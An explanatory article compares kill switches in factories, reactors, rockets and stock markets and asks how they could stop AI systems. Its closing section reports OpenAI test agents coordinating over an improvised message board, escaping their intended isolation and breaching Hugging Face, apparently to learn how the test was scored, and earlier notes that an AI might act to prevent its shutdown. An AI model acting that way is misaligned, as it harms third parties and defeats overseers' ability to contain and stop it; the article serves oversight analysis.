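# Autonomous and human-operated kill switches for AI, and whether there should be a master switch

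## What a kill switch is and how the two kinds differ

A kill switch stops a system as fast as possible in an emergency, even if that damages the equipment, whereas an ordinary shutdown takes a machine through its closing steps in order and leaves it undamaged. Factories, railways, motorboats and power stations use kill switches, and designers keep them simple enough for a panicking operator or a passer-by to work.

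Policymakers and AI companies have borrowed the term for artificial intelligence, where it can mean anything from ending one program to cutting the power to a data centre. The Indian Express (2026) traces the latest wave of interest to fears of catastrophic harm and a string of hacking incidents. In one of them, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using accounts. People disagree about whether a machine or a person should trigger the stop, and about whether anyone should have a master switch, a single mechanism or authority able to stop many AI systems across developers or countries.

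### Four steps

Every kill switch involves four steps: detecting a danger, deciding that it warrants a stop, stopping the system, and confirming that the system has stopped and will stay stopped. An autonomous kill switch makes the decision itself, usually by comparing sensor readings with a limit its designers set beforehand. A human-operated kill switch acts only when a person triggers it. The other three steps can be identical in both kinds. For example, a smoke detector can alert a person or signal a relay, and either one can cut the power in the same way.

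The simplest human-operated kill switch is the red button on a factory machine, which a worker hits on seeing a sleeve caught in a roller. A European Commission document on emergency stops describes the device as a control that gives the stop command and the components that then halt the hazardous functions as quickly as possible, without creating further risks. According to *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, published by the US standards institute NIST, the stop order must hold until someone deliberately overrides it, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The European Union's 2023 machinery regulation also requires lockable power isolators wherever an operator cannot personally check that the energy is still off.

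A nuclear reactor has both an autonomous and a human-operated switch. Its protection system measures neutron levels, coolant pressure and temperature, and logic circuits compare the readings with fixed limits. Each quantity typically has several separate sensors, so that one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. If a set number of them show a reading outside the limit, the system releases control rods into the core without needing an operator's approval, and the chain reaction dies away within seconds. Operators can also insert the same rods by pressing a button. In either case, they confirm the shutdown by checking the position of the rods and the falling neutron count.

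A train driver's dead man's switch is autonomous, even though the driver is touching it the whole time. The driver must keep a pedal or handle pressed, and the brakes come on if the pressure stops. If the driver faints, the train stops without anyone deciding to stop it. Some railways add a vigilance alarm, which flashes a lamp and sounds a buzzer, and the train makes an emergency stop unless the driver presses a button in time. This is a stop-by-default rule, under which an alarm stops the system unless a person clears it in time, so the driver can keep the train running but doesn't have to be awake for it to stop.

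### Fail-safe design and its limits

Engineers call a device fail-safe when the loss of power or of a signal causes a stop. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops them in and stops the reaction. The European Union's machinery regulation applies the same principle to protective devices. If one component is missing or fails, the device must prevent the moving parts from starting or stop them. A switch that needs working power and an intact wire to send its stop command is likely to fail in the kind of accident where it is needed.

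Cutting the power is not always safe, though. The same regulation requires lifting machinery to keep its load from falling freely when the power fails. A driverless car that stops in a motorway lane is still a danger. University of York guidance on human control of AI therefore describes a minimum risk state, such as standing at the side of the road, which the car has to keep operating to reach. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, lists this problem among the difficulties of building off-switches for AI, because another system has to take over when one goes down during a critical task such as driving.

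Fail-safe design also protects only against faults that interrupt the signal it monitors. On 31 January 2003, the driver of a passenger train near Waterfall, in New South Wales, had a heart attack at the controls. His dead man's pedal should have braked the train, but the weight of his unconscious body appears to have held it down, falsely signalling that he was still in control. The train entered a 60 km/h curve at 117 km/h and left the rails, killing seven people, including the driver. In a report on a different accident, the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, says that in certain circumstances the weight of the lower leg alone keeps the pedal at the correct pressure, whether or not the driver is incapacitated.

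The human backup also failed at Waterfall. A guard in the rear carriage could have applied the emergency brake but did not. His lawyer told the inquiry that he had been in a microsleep for up to 30 seconds, and an investigator said the working culture put the driver so firmly in charge that a guard found it hard to intervene. The train had a vigilance system of the kind described above, but the railway had not yet switched it on.

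An autonomous switch is itself a complex electrical system, with sensors, wiring, a power supply, logic and often software, any of which can go wrong. The result can be a false trip, which is a shutdown when there was no danger, or a missed trip, which is a failure to shut down when there was. Fail-safe design turns many would-be missed trips into false ones. A false trip does little harm when it stops a lathe, but more when it stops a system that hospitals or banks rely on.

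Detection is harder still with AI. According to the University of York, confidence in an "automated off switch" depends on whether it can reliably detect undesirable behaviour and act fast enough to prevent harm, which is harder to assess when a machine learning system adapts while in use. Nobody has as good a gauge for an agent exceeding its instructions as a temperature limit is for a reactor. Song and colleagues cite Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls. That counts against a crude automatic trigger, but it is hardly an argument for leaving everything to people, since they also expect human operators' thinking speed, expertise and attention to limit what those operators can control. Song and colleagues also warn that an AI system, unlike a factory, might take actions that prevent people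 from shutting it down.

### What "off" means for an AI model

A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, that people can copy and run elsewhere. Running the model to produce answers or actions is called inference, and a large developer does this on many machines at once. According to The Indian Express, there is no single plug to pull because the computing is spread over data centres around the world, with backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage. "Off" can therefore mean at least six things.

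| What someone does | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Stops one agent | That agent's run | Other agents, and programs the agent has already started elsewhere |
| Revokes its credentials | Its use of the accounts and services that those passwords and keys open | Its computation, and any access through keys that nobody knew it had |
| Ends user access | Use by outside customers | The developer's own use of the model |
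| Stops inference | All answers and actions of the model on the developer's machines | Training, and copies on other people's machines |
| Halts training | Further learning | Use of every version already saved |
| Powers down a data centre | Everything running in that building | The same model in other buildings |

All six stops leave the weights intact. A storage drive keeps its contents without electricity, and a halted training run normally loses only the work done since the last saved copy. The stops are therefore reversible, which is a reason to use them early and on modest evidence. But whoever restarts the system gets the same model back, with whatever fault prompted the stop. Deleting the weights would be a seventh and much more drastic act, and it would remove only the copies that the person deleting them knows about and controls. If a developer has published the weights, or a thief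 has taken them, no switch on the developer's premises will stop the copies running elsewhere.

The table also shows why confirmation is difficult with AI. A factory worker can see that the roller has stopped, but an engineer who ends an agent's process has to check that the agent did not start another one elsewhere and that every key it held no longer works. Revoking credentials may be the more useful first step against an agent that has already got into other people's systems. Stopping inference does more when the fault is in the model itself, because every agent that runs on the model shares that fault.

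### Reach, and who holds the switch

A master switch differs from other kill switches in its reach. Reach varies even inside a factory. According to the NIST guide, where machines work together in a complex installation, the emergency stop may also have to halt equipment upstream and downstream. A master switch for AI would have to reach across competing companies, and perhaps across countries with different laws.

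Arguments about kill switches often confuse three questions. The first is whether a person or a circuit triggers the switch at the moment of danger. The second is how much it stops, which could be one agent, one company's model, or every large model in a country. The third is who holds the switch, meaning which person or body is entitled to trigger it. An autonomous switch also has a holder, who sets its limits and can disarm it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a company can hold an autonomous switch that shuts down a single agent, and a government can hold a human-operated one that covers a whole industry, which is roughly what the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress would give the Department of Homeland Security.

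Objections also confuse how much a switch can stop with who triggers it. The Indian Express reports the worry that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch. That is a strong objection to a switch with wide reach, since anyone who stole access could stop everything, but it has little bearing on whether a person or a machine should trigger it. The complaint that people react too slowly does bear on who should trigger it, but someone can accept that complaint completely and still think that no government should hold a master switch.

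### How the idea entered AI policy

The phrase "kill switch" reached a wide public in May 2024, after a summit of governments and AI companies in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by February 2025. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) called the pledge a "so-called kill switch", a label that other press coverage also used. In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), companies agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds.

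Judged by the four steps, this is a weak kill switch. The companies detect danger through their own risk assessments, using thresholds they set with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The text describes no mechanism for stopping a model already in use, and it leaves confirmation to public reporting, from which companies may withhold sensitive commercial information. Sloan pointed out at the time that the agreement had no legal weight and did not bind competitors who had not joined. The companies did, however, jointly promise to treat some level of risk as a reason to stop.

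The European Union's AI Act requires something closer to the factory button. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a system that its human overseers can interrupt "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. The required stop is therefore human-operated and applies to a single system. The provider may build the means of oversight into the product or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, and the overseers' powers need only be "appropriate and proportionate".

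Under the same article, overseers must be able to remain aware of a weak point in this arrangement, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much, because people who supervise a system that is nearly always right come to trust it, and those who trust it most are the most likely to miss a failure. A stop button lets such a person halt the system but does very little to help them decide when to do so.

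Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed it, largely because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

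## How rockets moved from a safety officer to an onboard computer

A large rocket that veers off course can crash into a town with much of its fuel still on board, so launch authorities require a way to stop it in flight. In the United States, a person on the ground triggered this kill switch until 2017. On many launches, a computer on the rocket now triggers the switch. Rocketry is one of the few fields to have replaced a human-operated switch with an autonomous one for the same task.

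### The officer and the radio command

At the US Air Force's launch ranges, radars tracked the rocket while it sent back telemetry, a radio stream of measurements such as position and speed. Phipps, in *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*, describes how an officer watched a display that compared the rocket's flight with its planned path and a set of protection zones. If the rocket broke a limit, the officer sent a radio command that armed and fired the termination system. Explosive charges then scattered the propellant, so the rocket lost thrust and its debris fell inside a controlled area.

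Many of the limits apply to the rocket's impact point, which is where it would land if its engines stopped at that moment. The impact point also makes it easy to confirm an abort. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, treats an abort as complete when the impact point stops moving or the net thrust reaches zero (*Flight Abort Rule Development*, 2021).

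Much of this switch was on the ground. An older FAA rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists its activation switches, transmitters, antennas and auxiliary stations, along with the power and air conditioning they depended on. A fault in this equipment could leave the officer unable to track or stop the rocket.

### The computer on board

The Autonomous Flight Safety System moves the whole process onto the rocket. Herman's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* describes redundant processors that take readings from satellite navigation and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The processors compare those readings with mission rules that safety staff loaded before launch. If the rocket breaks a rule, the system can destroy it without any message from the ground.

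Engineers first tested such systems on "ride along" flights, where, as Phipps explains, the computer had no control over the termination system. SpaceX used test flights to refine its design, while Air Force safety staff prepared the rules for each flight and studied the data afterwards. These flights let engineers look for false trips without losing a rocket to a wrong decision.

The computer first had real control on 19 February 2017, when a SpaceX Falcon 9 took off from Florida with supplies for the International Space Station. The 45th Space Wing, the Air Force unit that ran the Florida range, called it the first launch with the autonomous system on either the Eastern or the Western Range.

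### Why the Air Force made the change

Most of the reasons Herman gives concern money and pace. The ground equipment was ageing, and the range had fewer staff while working towards 48 launches a year by 2020. An onboard system needs fewer people at consoles and far less tracking equipment to maintain. It also keeps working after the rocket passes over the horizon, out of view of ground stations, and can handle several boosters flying back to land at once. Herman's article is an Air Force public affairs piece, so its praise for the system deserves some caution, but Herman doesn't claim that the officers had been making bad decisions.

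Speed was another reason. The FAA says hardware delays are typically less than a second, but when a person is involved, they usually cause the longest delay, and its length is very uncertain. Officers tend to take longer when the rocket looked normal until it failed. The flight limits have to allow for these delays, so a slower switch needs limits set further from the people they protect, which leaves a healthy rocket less room to drift.

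But people are not always slower than computers. According to the same guidance, some officers train to send the command before the rocket crosses a limit, which makes their effective delay negative. They can see where the flight is heading, whereas a computer can do this only if its rules include the warning signs.

### A false trip from the ground

On 25 May 2017, three months after the Falcon 9 launch, the American company Rocket Lab flew its small Electron rocket for the first time, from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 km, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket. Range safety officials followed standard procedure and terminated the flight. Rocket Lab said in a statement published by SpaceNews that data from its own telemetry equipment confirmed the rocket was on its planned path and working normally.

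A contractor had misconfigured the equipment that turned the rocket's radio signals into data for the safety officials. socalTECH's *Rocket Lab Blames Flight Failure On Contractor* (2017) reports that the contractor had not switched on forward error correction, which lets a receiver repair damaged data. "You literally tick a box in some software," Rocket Lab's chief executive, Peter Beck, told SpaceNews. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), Electron's termination system shuts down the engines rather than blowing up the rocket, and the command ended a flight that was on course for orbit. This account, which blames a contractor, is Rocket Lab's own, although the FAA oversaw the investigation.

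Rocket Lab called the cause a "data loss time out". According to the FAA's later guidance, such a rule starts a timer when all tracking data disappears and ends the flight if the timer reaches zero. This is close to the stop-by-default rule on trains, except that the return of good data clears the alarm, rather than a driver pressing a button.

Choosing the length of the timer is difficult because nobody can tell in real time whether only the data has failed or the same fault has also sent the rocket off course. Destroying a rocket that has only lost its data adds risk, even over open ocean, where there may be ships and aircraft below, but waiting may be worse if the rocket is off course. The FAA therefore advises waiting long enough to cover ordinary dropouts if the rocket was flying normally, and generally ending the flight immediately if it was already beyond the limits of a useful mission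 when the data was lost.

Electron's switch was human-operated, but this did not prevent the false trip, because the officials were following a procedure written before launch that required them to stop the rocket if data was missing. An onboard computer would probably have avoided this mistake, since its position readings would not have passed through the contractor's equipment. It would still have needed a rule for what to do if it lost its own navigation data.

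### A slow stop on Starship

SpaceX's Starship made its first full flight on 20 April 2023. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost altitude and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. The FAA told SpacePolicyOnline that, according to SpaceX, the autonomous termination system had "activated as intended" (*Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD*, 2023).

That was accurate but incomplete. In September SpaceX published a fuller account, which Tesla Oracle reposted. The system had issued the destruct command automatically and all the detonators had fired as expected, but the rocket stayed in one piece for tens of seconds afterwards, which SpaceX called "an unexpected delay". It broke up 237.474 seconds after engine ignition. SpaceX said it had since enhanced the system and put the new design through its approval tests again.

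The computer had detected the danger and decided to stop the flight, but the third of the four steps failed because the charges did not break up the rocket promptly. A radio command from an officer to the same charges would presumably have had the same result, so the case is weak evidence against letting a computer decide. It is better evidence for checking that the system itself has stopped, rather than relying on a report that the switch has activated.

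The FAA had no reports of injuries to the public. It required 63 corrective actions for the accident as a whole (Air & Space Magazine, *What to Know Ahead of SpaceX’s Second Starship Test Flight on Saturday*) and cleared the second flight that November.

### What regulators require

US regulations require a more reliable switch when a failure could hurt more people. They measure this risk by conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties to expect if a particular failure happens. If that number is above 0.01 in areas outside the operator's control, the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations requires a "highly reliable" system. Its design reliability must be 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, which roughly means being 95 per cent sure that it would work at least 999 times in 1,000. The onboard equipment and any ground equipment must each meet that standard.

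The requirements are lighter for figures between 0.001 and 0.01. FAA's *Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System Design, Test, and Documentation* (2025), a draft published for comment, proposes a reliability of 0.900. It counts both missed and false trips against reliability, so a switch that never missed a dangerous rocket could still fail the standard if it destroyed too many safe ones.

To demonstrate 0.999 reliability by trials alone, engineers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. Instead, they analyze the design and test the parts and the assembled system. The FAA's draft, written for the lighter standard, describes the main tests. Engineers push sample components beyond the conditions they expect in flight, and never fly those samples. They check the components that will fly for defects, and they test the entire system before launch. The draft also recommends using redundant parts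 and physically separating them, so that one event is less likely to disable every copy.

The regulations require a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software, and they bar anyone from approving their own work. Licence applicants must also give the FAA the numerical criteria for each abort rule, a map of the limits, and a description of the data that will be available in normal and malfunctioning flight. Air Force safety staff developed the mission rules for the 2017 Falcon 9 launch, so the company, which wanted its rocket to reach orbit, did not have the final say on when to destroy it.

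The regulations also forbid limits that would lead to an abort that puts the public at more risk than letting the rocket continue. The FAA's example is an Ariane 5 that took off in the wrong direction in January 2018. A rocket like that may be working normally, and the FAA would let it fly on as long as the risk along its new path is acceptable. If flying on could take a rocket past a limit, the system must act before the rocket reaches conditions that could disable the switch.

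### People still decide, but earlier

Howard Schindzielorz, the chief engineer of the 45th Space Wing, told Herman that his team still wrote the mission rules and that automation "shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process". Before launch, people choose which places to protect, how much risk to accept and how long to wait for missing data. During the flight, the computer only compares readings with those choices.

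When the rules are set before the flight, analysts can take weeks over a question that an officer had seconds to answer. They can also simulate failures and have somebody else check the result. The FAA says that even human officers need clear rules before the flight, and it considers numerical rules, if sufficient, "far more reliable" than a person's judgement that a rocket is behaving erratically.

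The disadvantage of an onboard computer is that nobody can step in when a rocket fails in a way the rule-writers did not foresee. Under an "obviously erratic" rule, human officers could stop a rocket that was plainly out of control even if it had broken no numerical limit. A computer cannot apply a rule that depends on subjective judgement. Engineers can replace part of the rule with measurements, such as how fast the rocket is spinning or whether its impact point has stopped moving forward. But these measurements cover only the kinds of erratic flight that somebody anticipated, and the FAA calls the original rule an important precaution against unforeseen failures.

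### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FAA warns against rules that require knowledge of the future, such as one to abort if the rocket will endanger a certain place. Analysts have to turn that aim into limits on things the system can measure now. They can calculate where the wreckage would fall from the rocket's position and velocity, and population data shows who lives there. A rule to stop an AI model if it is about to cause serious harm also requires knowledge of the future, but an AI system has no equivalent of a rocket's impact point or a reactor's temperature limit.

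Some limits on AI agents resemble the line on a map that a rocket must not cross. For example, software can check whether an agent has contacted a network address outside a permitted list. But crossing the line is a better indicator of danger for a rocket, because analysts draw the line based on where debris would land. An agent that contacts an unlisted address may have made a harmless mistake, and it can still do damage while using only permitted addresses.

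The testing is also harder to copy for AI. A rocket's powered flight lasts minutes, and engineers can list most of the ways it might fail. Developers update AI models often and customers find new uses for them, so rules that fit a model at approval may not fit it a few months later. Unforeseen failures are the exception for a well-understood rocket but may be the main problem with AI, and a computer applying rules written in advance is worst at catching them.

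## Automatic trading halts and the Knight Capital loss

Unlike a rocket, which cannot react to the limits programmed into its safety computer, stock traders can react to an exchange's limits because the exchange publishes them in advance. Markets therefore show how people behave when they know exactly what will trip an automatic switch. Knight Capital also lost a large sum when a system with no automatic switch failed.

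### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs began sending huge numbers of unintended orders to the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

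The program passed customers' orders to exchanges, splitting them into smaller ones where necessary. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had counted the shares traded so that it could stop when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. If anything started that code again, it would send orders without limit.

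In late July 2012, Knight installed replacement code that responded to the same setting that had once switched on the old code. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started the old code, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions.

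Knight had warnings before trading began. From about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named both the program and the old code. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9.30, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and its updates lagged when trading was heavy.

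Even then, nobody disconnected the program, and it kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They could have disconnected the program without understanding the fault, which is much of the value of a kill switch.

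### The limits Knight should have had

US law already required an automatic safeguard. The market-access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The controls have to work before an order reaches an exchange, because afterwards the broker may already own the shares.

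This amounts to an autonomous kill switch that can stop one broker's orders while everyone else keeps trading. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times that figure, so they would have exceeded even a very loose limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

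The rule also requires an annual review and a certificate from the chief executive. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if this program malfunctioned. Ten months before the failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and had fixed only the system involved. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

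### Pausing the whole US market

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares and share options on every US exchange when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. The exchanges write the rules together, and the SEC approves them.

The exchanges introduced the first circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day in the 1987 crash. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a presidential task force had observed that the crash caused unplanned halts through "chaos and system failure", and argued that planned halts would be better. The Working Group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with advisers from trading firms.

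A pause gives traders time to find out why prices are falling and gives buyers time to appear. Closing for the day would give them more time, but it would also stop people with good reasons to trade from doing so. In an interview with Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Hui Chen makes this point and says circuit breakers have to balance protection from panic selling against the needs of those investors.

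The exchanges found this balance hard to strike. The breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5 per cent in the Dow stopped trading for 30 minutes. Prices fell again after the restart, and trading ended for the day when the total decline reached about 7 per cent. The consensus afterwards was that the limits were too low. Traders may also have sold more because the two limits were close together and they knew the second would end trading. The exchanges raised the limits to 10, 20 and 30 per cent, but these were too high to stop the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes.

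The current limits date from 2012. A fall of 7 per cent pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent pauses it for another 15. Each pause can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3.25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

### Four halts in March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the 7 per cent limit tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On 16 March it tripped one second after the market opened, before most of the index's shares had begun trading. The 13 and 20 per cent limits did not trip.

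A computer receives a new index value every second and sends a message when the index crosses a limit. The exchanges then halt trading in each share. In March, trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped promptly. The Chicago exchange CME, which trades futures on the index, was not connected to this data feed, so its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and stopped trading by hand. These manual halts were slower, taking about a minute each even though staff were already on the call and expecting them. Buyers and sellers traded about 4,400 contracts in those gaps.

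The automatic part depended heavily on one index, which S&P Dow Jones Indices calculated in three data centres. The index had no fully independent backup, and the Working Group called this a "single point of failure". The company said it planned to have a separate organisation run a backup.

The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings subsided after trading resumed, and the combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions was about the same as a normal opening. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, also found that prices stabilised and selling pressure eased, although Investment Executive reports that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened after the halts. Both studies came from bodies that represent exchanges, and neither could show what would have happened on those days without a halt. Chen,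 however, told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the limit, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### Planning the restart

Restarting trading in thousands of shares takes more preparation than stopping it, because each share needs a new price to replace the one from before the halt. Traders can place and cancel orders on most exchanges during the halt, and the exchange where each share has its main listing then holds an auction to set the new price. Other exchanges effectively wait for that auction. In March 2020, all S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

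The exchanges have since changed the order of the restart so that index futures reopen five minutes before shares, which gives traders a price to guide them when the auctions begin.

The exchanges also rehearse for market-wide halts. In 2019, while preparing to test how the market would open on the day after a 20 per cent fall, the main exchanges found that their plans differed. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020 and tested it that September. The market has never needed the procedure, but preparing for the test let the exchanges resolve the disagreement before a real closure. In a 2022 filing published by the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange proposed requirements that it join every industry-wide test and that the exchanges report on any future halt.

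### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent 2015. It tracked the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and applied to rises as well as falls.

| | United States since 2012 | China in January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First limit | 7 per cent fall: 15-minute pause | 5 per cent move: 15-minute pause |
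| Second limit | 13 per cent fall: 15-minute pause | 7 per cent move: closed for the day |
| Third limit | 20 per cent fall: closed for the day | None |
| Late in the day | No pauses from 3.25 p.m., but the third limit still applies | 5 per cent move after 2.30 p.m.: closed for the day |

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, the index crossed the 5 per cent limit at 13.12. Trading restarted at 13.27 and ended for the day at 13.33, according to *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) and a second notice, both from HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange company. Shanghai Daily's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* reports that the Chinese regulator defended the breaker the next day, saying the market needed time to adapt.

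On Thursday the first halt came at 9.42. Trading restarted at 9.57, and one minute later the exchange suspended it for the day. A few trades still went through while the computers calculated the index and processed each halt, so the actual falls were 5.38 and 7.21 per cent, according to 唐 (2016). The authorities suspended the breaker that evening. In Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator said, "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect," but denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump.

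China had planned how trading would restart after a pause. According to an earlier notice from HKEX, traders could place and cancel orders during the pause, and trading would resume with an auction. But the pause came after a 5 per cent fall, and a further drop of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In the US, the first two limits were six percentage points apart, and reaching the second would only trigger another short pause.

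The first limit was also within the market's ordinary range. BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, calculated that the breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer. By comparison, the Working Group counted 16 falls of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 since 1962.

Jackson (2016) notes in *China reverses course on circuit-breaker mechanism, highlighting continued financial policy uncertainty* that the index rose about 2 per cent on the first day without the breaker. The rise is weak evidence that the breaker had caused the falls, because the regulator had also announced new restrictions on share sales by large shareholders. Analysts at the bank UBS had partly attributed Monday's fall to the approaching end of a ban on such sales.

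### Do traders race to beat the halt?

The suspected cause of China's trouble is the "magnet effect", in which the prospect of a halt pushes prices towards the limit that triggers it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model how this could happen even without panic. Investors could not sell during a halt if bad news arrived, so they become less willing to hold shares as the limit gets closer. Prices then fall to attract buyers, which brings the halt nearer and makes other investors want to sell.

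They then examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a limit, price swings and trading volume grew, and sharp falls became more likely. The model predicts this, but a market in serious trouble might well behave the same way without a breaker.

Fear of being locked in by a halt may also have driven selling on 4 January 2016. According to the UBS note published by 鉅亨網 (2016), the index had spent most of the morning about 4 per cent down. After the first halt, it went from 5 to 7 per cent down in six minutes, which accounted for 11 per cent of the day's turnover in its shares. Yet a broker told Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) that investors had rushed to sell because they feared a further fall. Selling for that reason looks the same in the data as selling for fear of being locked in.

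The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. The S&P 500 fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March 2020 and 12.18 per cent on 16 March without reaching the next limit. These two days show that nearing a limit does not always lead to a halt, but a magnet effect could still make one more likely, and the index did reach 7 per cent on four of the five days when it fell at least 6. For lack of data, the group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent limit, which is the closest equivalent to China's 7 per cent limit because it is the only US limit that closes the market for the day. The World Federation of Exchanges study provides more direct evidence against the effect. According to Global Trading, it found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

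The US and Chinese evidence may not conflict. Traders have less reason to rush to trade before a halt when it is rare and lasts 15 minutes than when it is likely and lasts until the next day. Traders in both markets plan around a known automatic trigger, so designers cannot judge a limit only by how often past prices would have crossed it.

Changing what trips the halt might help. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a trigger based on the size of price swings attracts prices less than one based on the price itself. Chen suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading. Such triggers are harder for traders to anticipate, but participants in the US review valued the certainty and simplicity of the existing rule. Designers of a master switch for AI would face the same trade-off if they published its trigger.

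European exchanges do not use a market-wide trigger. They usually halt a single share for a few minutes when its price drops sharply, then hold an auction (Croft, 2020, *频频熔断,各国熔断机制有何不同*). This means nobody has to fear that the whole market will close, but nothing stops a general fall. Milan's main index lost 17 per cent in a day in March 2020 without a market-wide halt.

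## OpenAI's shutdown procedure after the Hugging Face breach

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack and OpenAI could switch off the agents. Neither company linked the attack to OpenAI's agents until 20 July, a week after it had ended. A stock exchange, by contrast, can both see a crash and halt it, because the trading takes place on its own computers.

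OpenAI had switched off some of its models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could find and exploit security flaws. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and intended the agents to work separately, without direct access to the internet. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. They were apparently looking for clues to how OpenAI scored the test.

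### Who noticed, and who could stop the agents

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents, before and after the breach. The table draws on OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who or what noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July |
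| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the agents' activity had knocked out a server | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring flagged an intrusion | Hugging Face shut the intruder out of its systems |
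| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity at 12.03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17.37 UTC |

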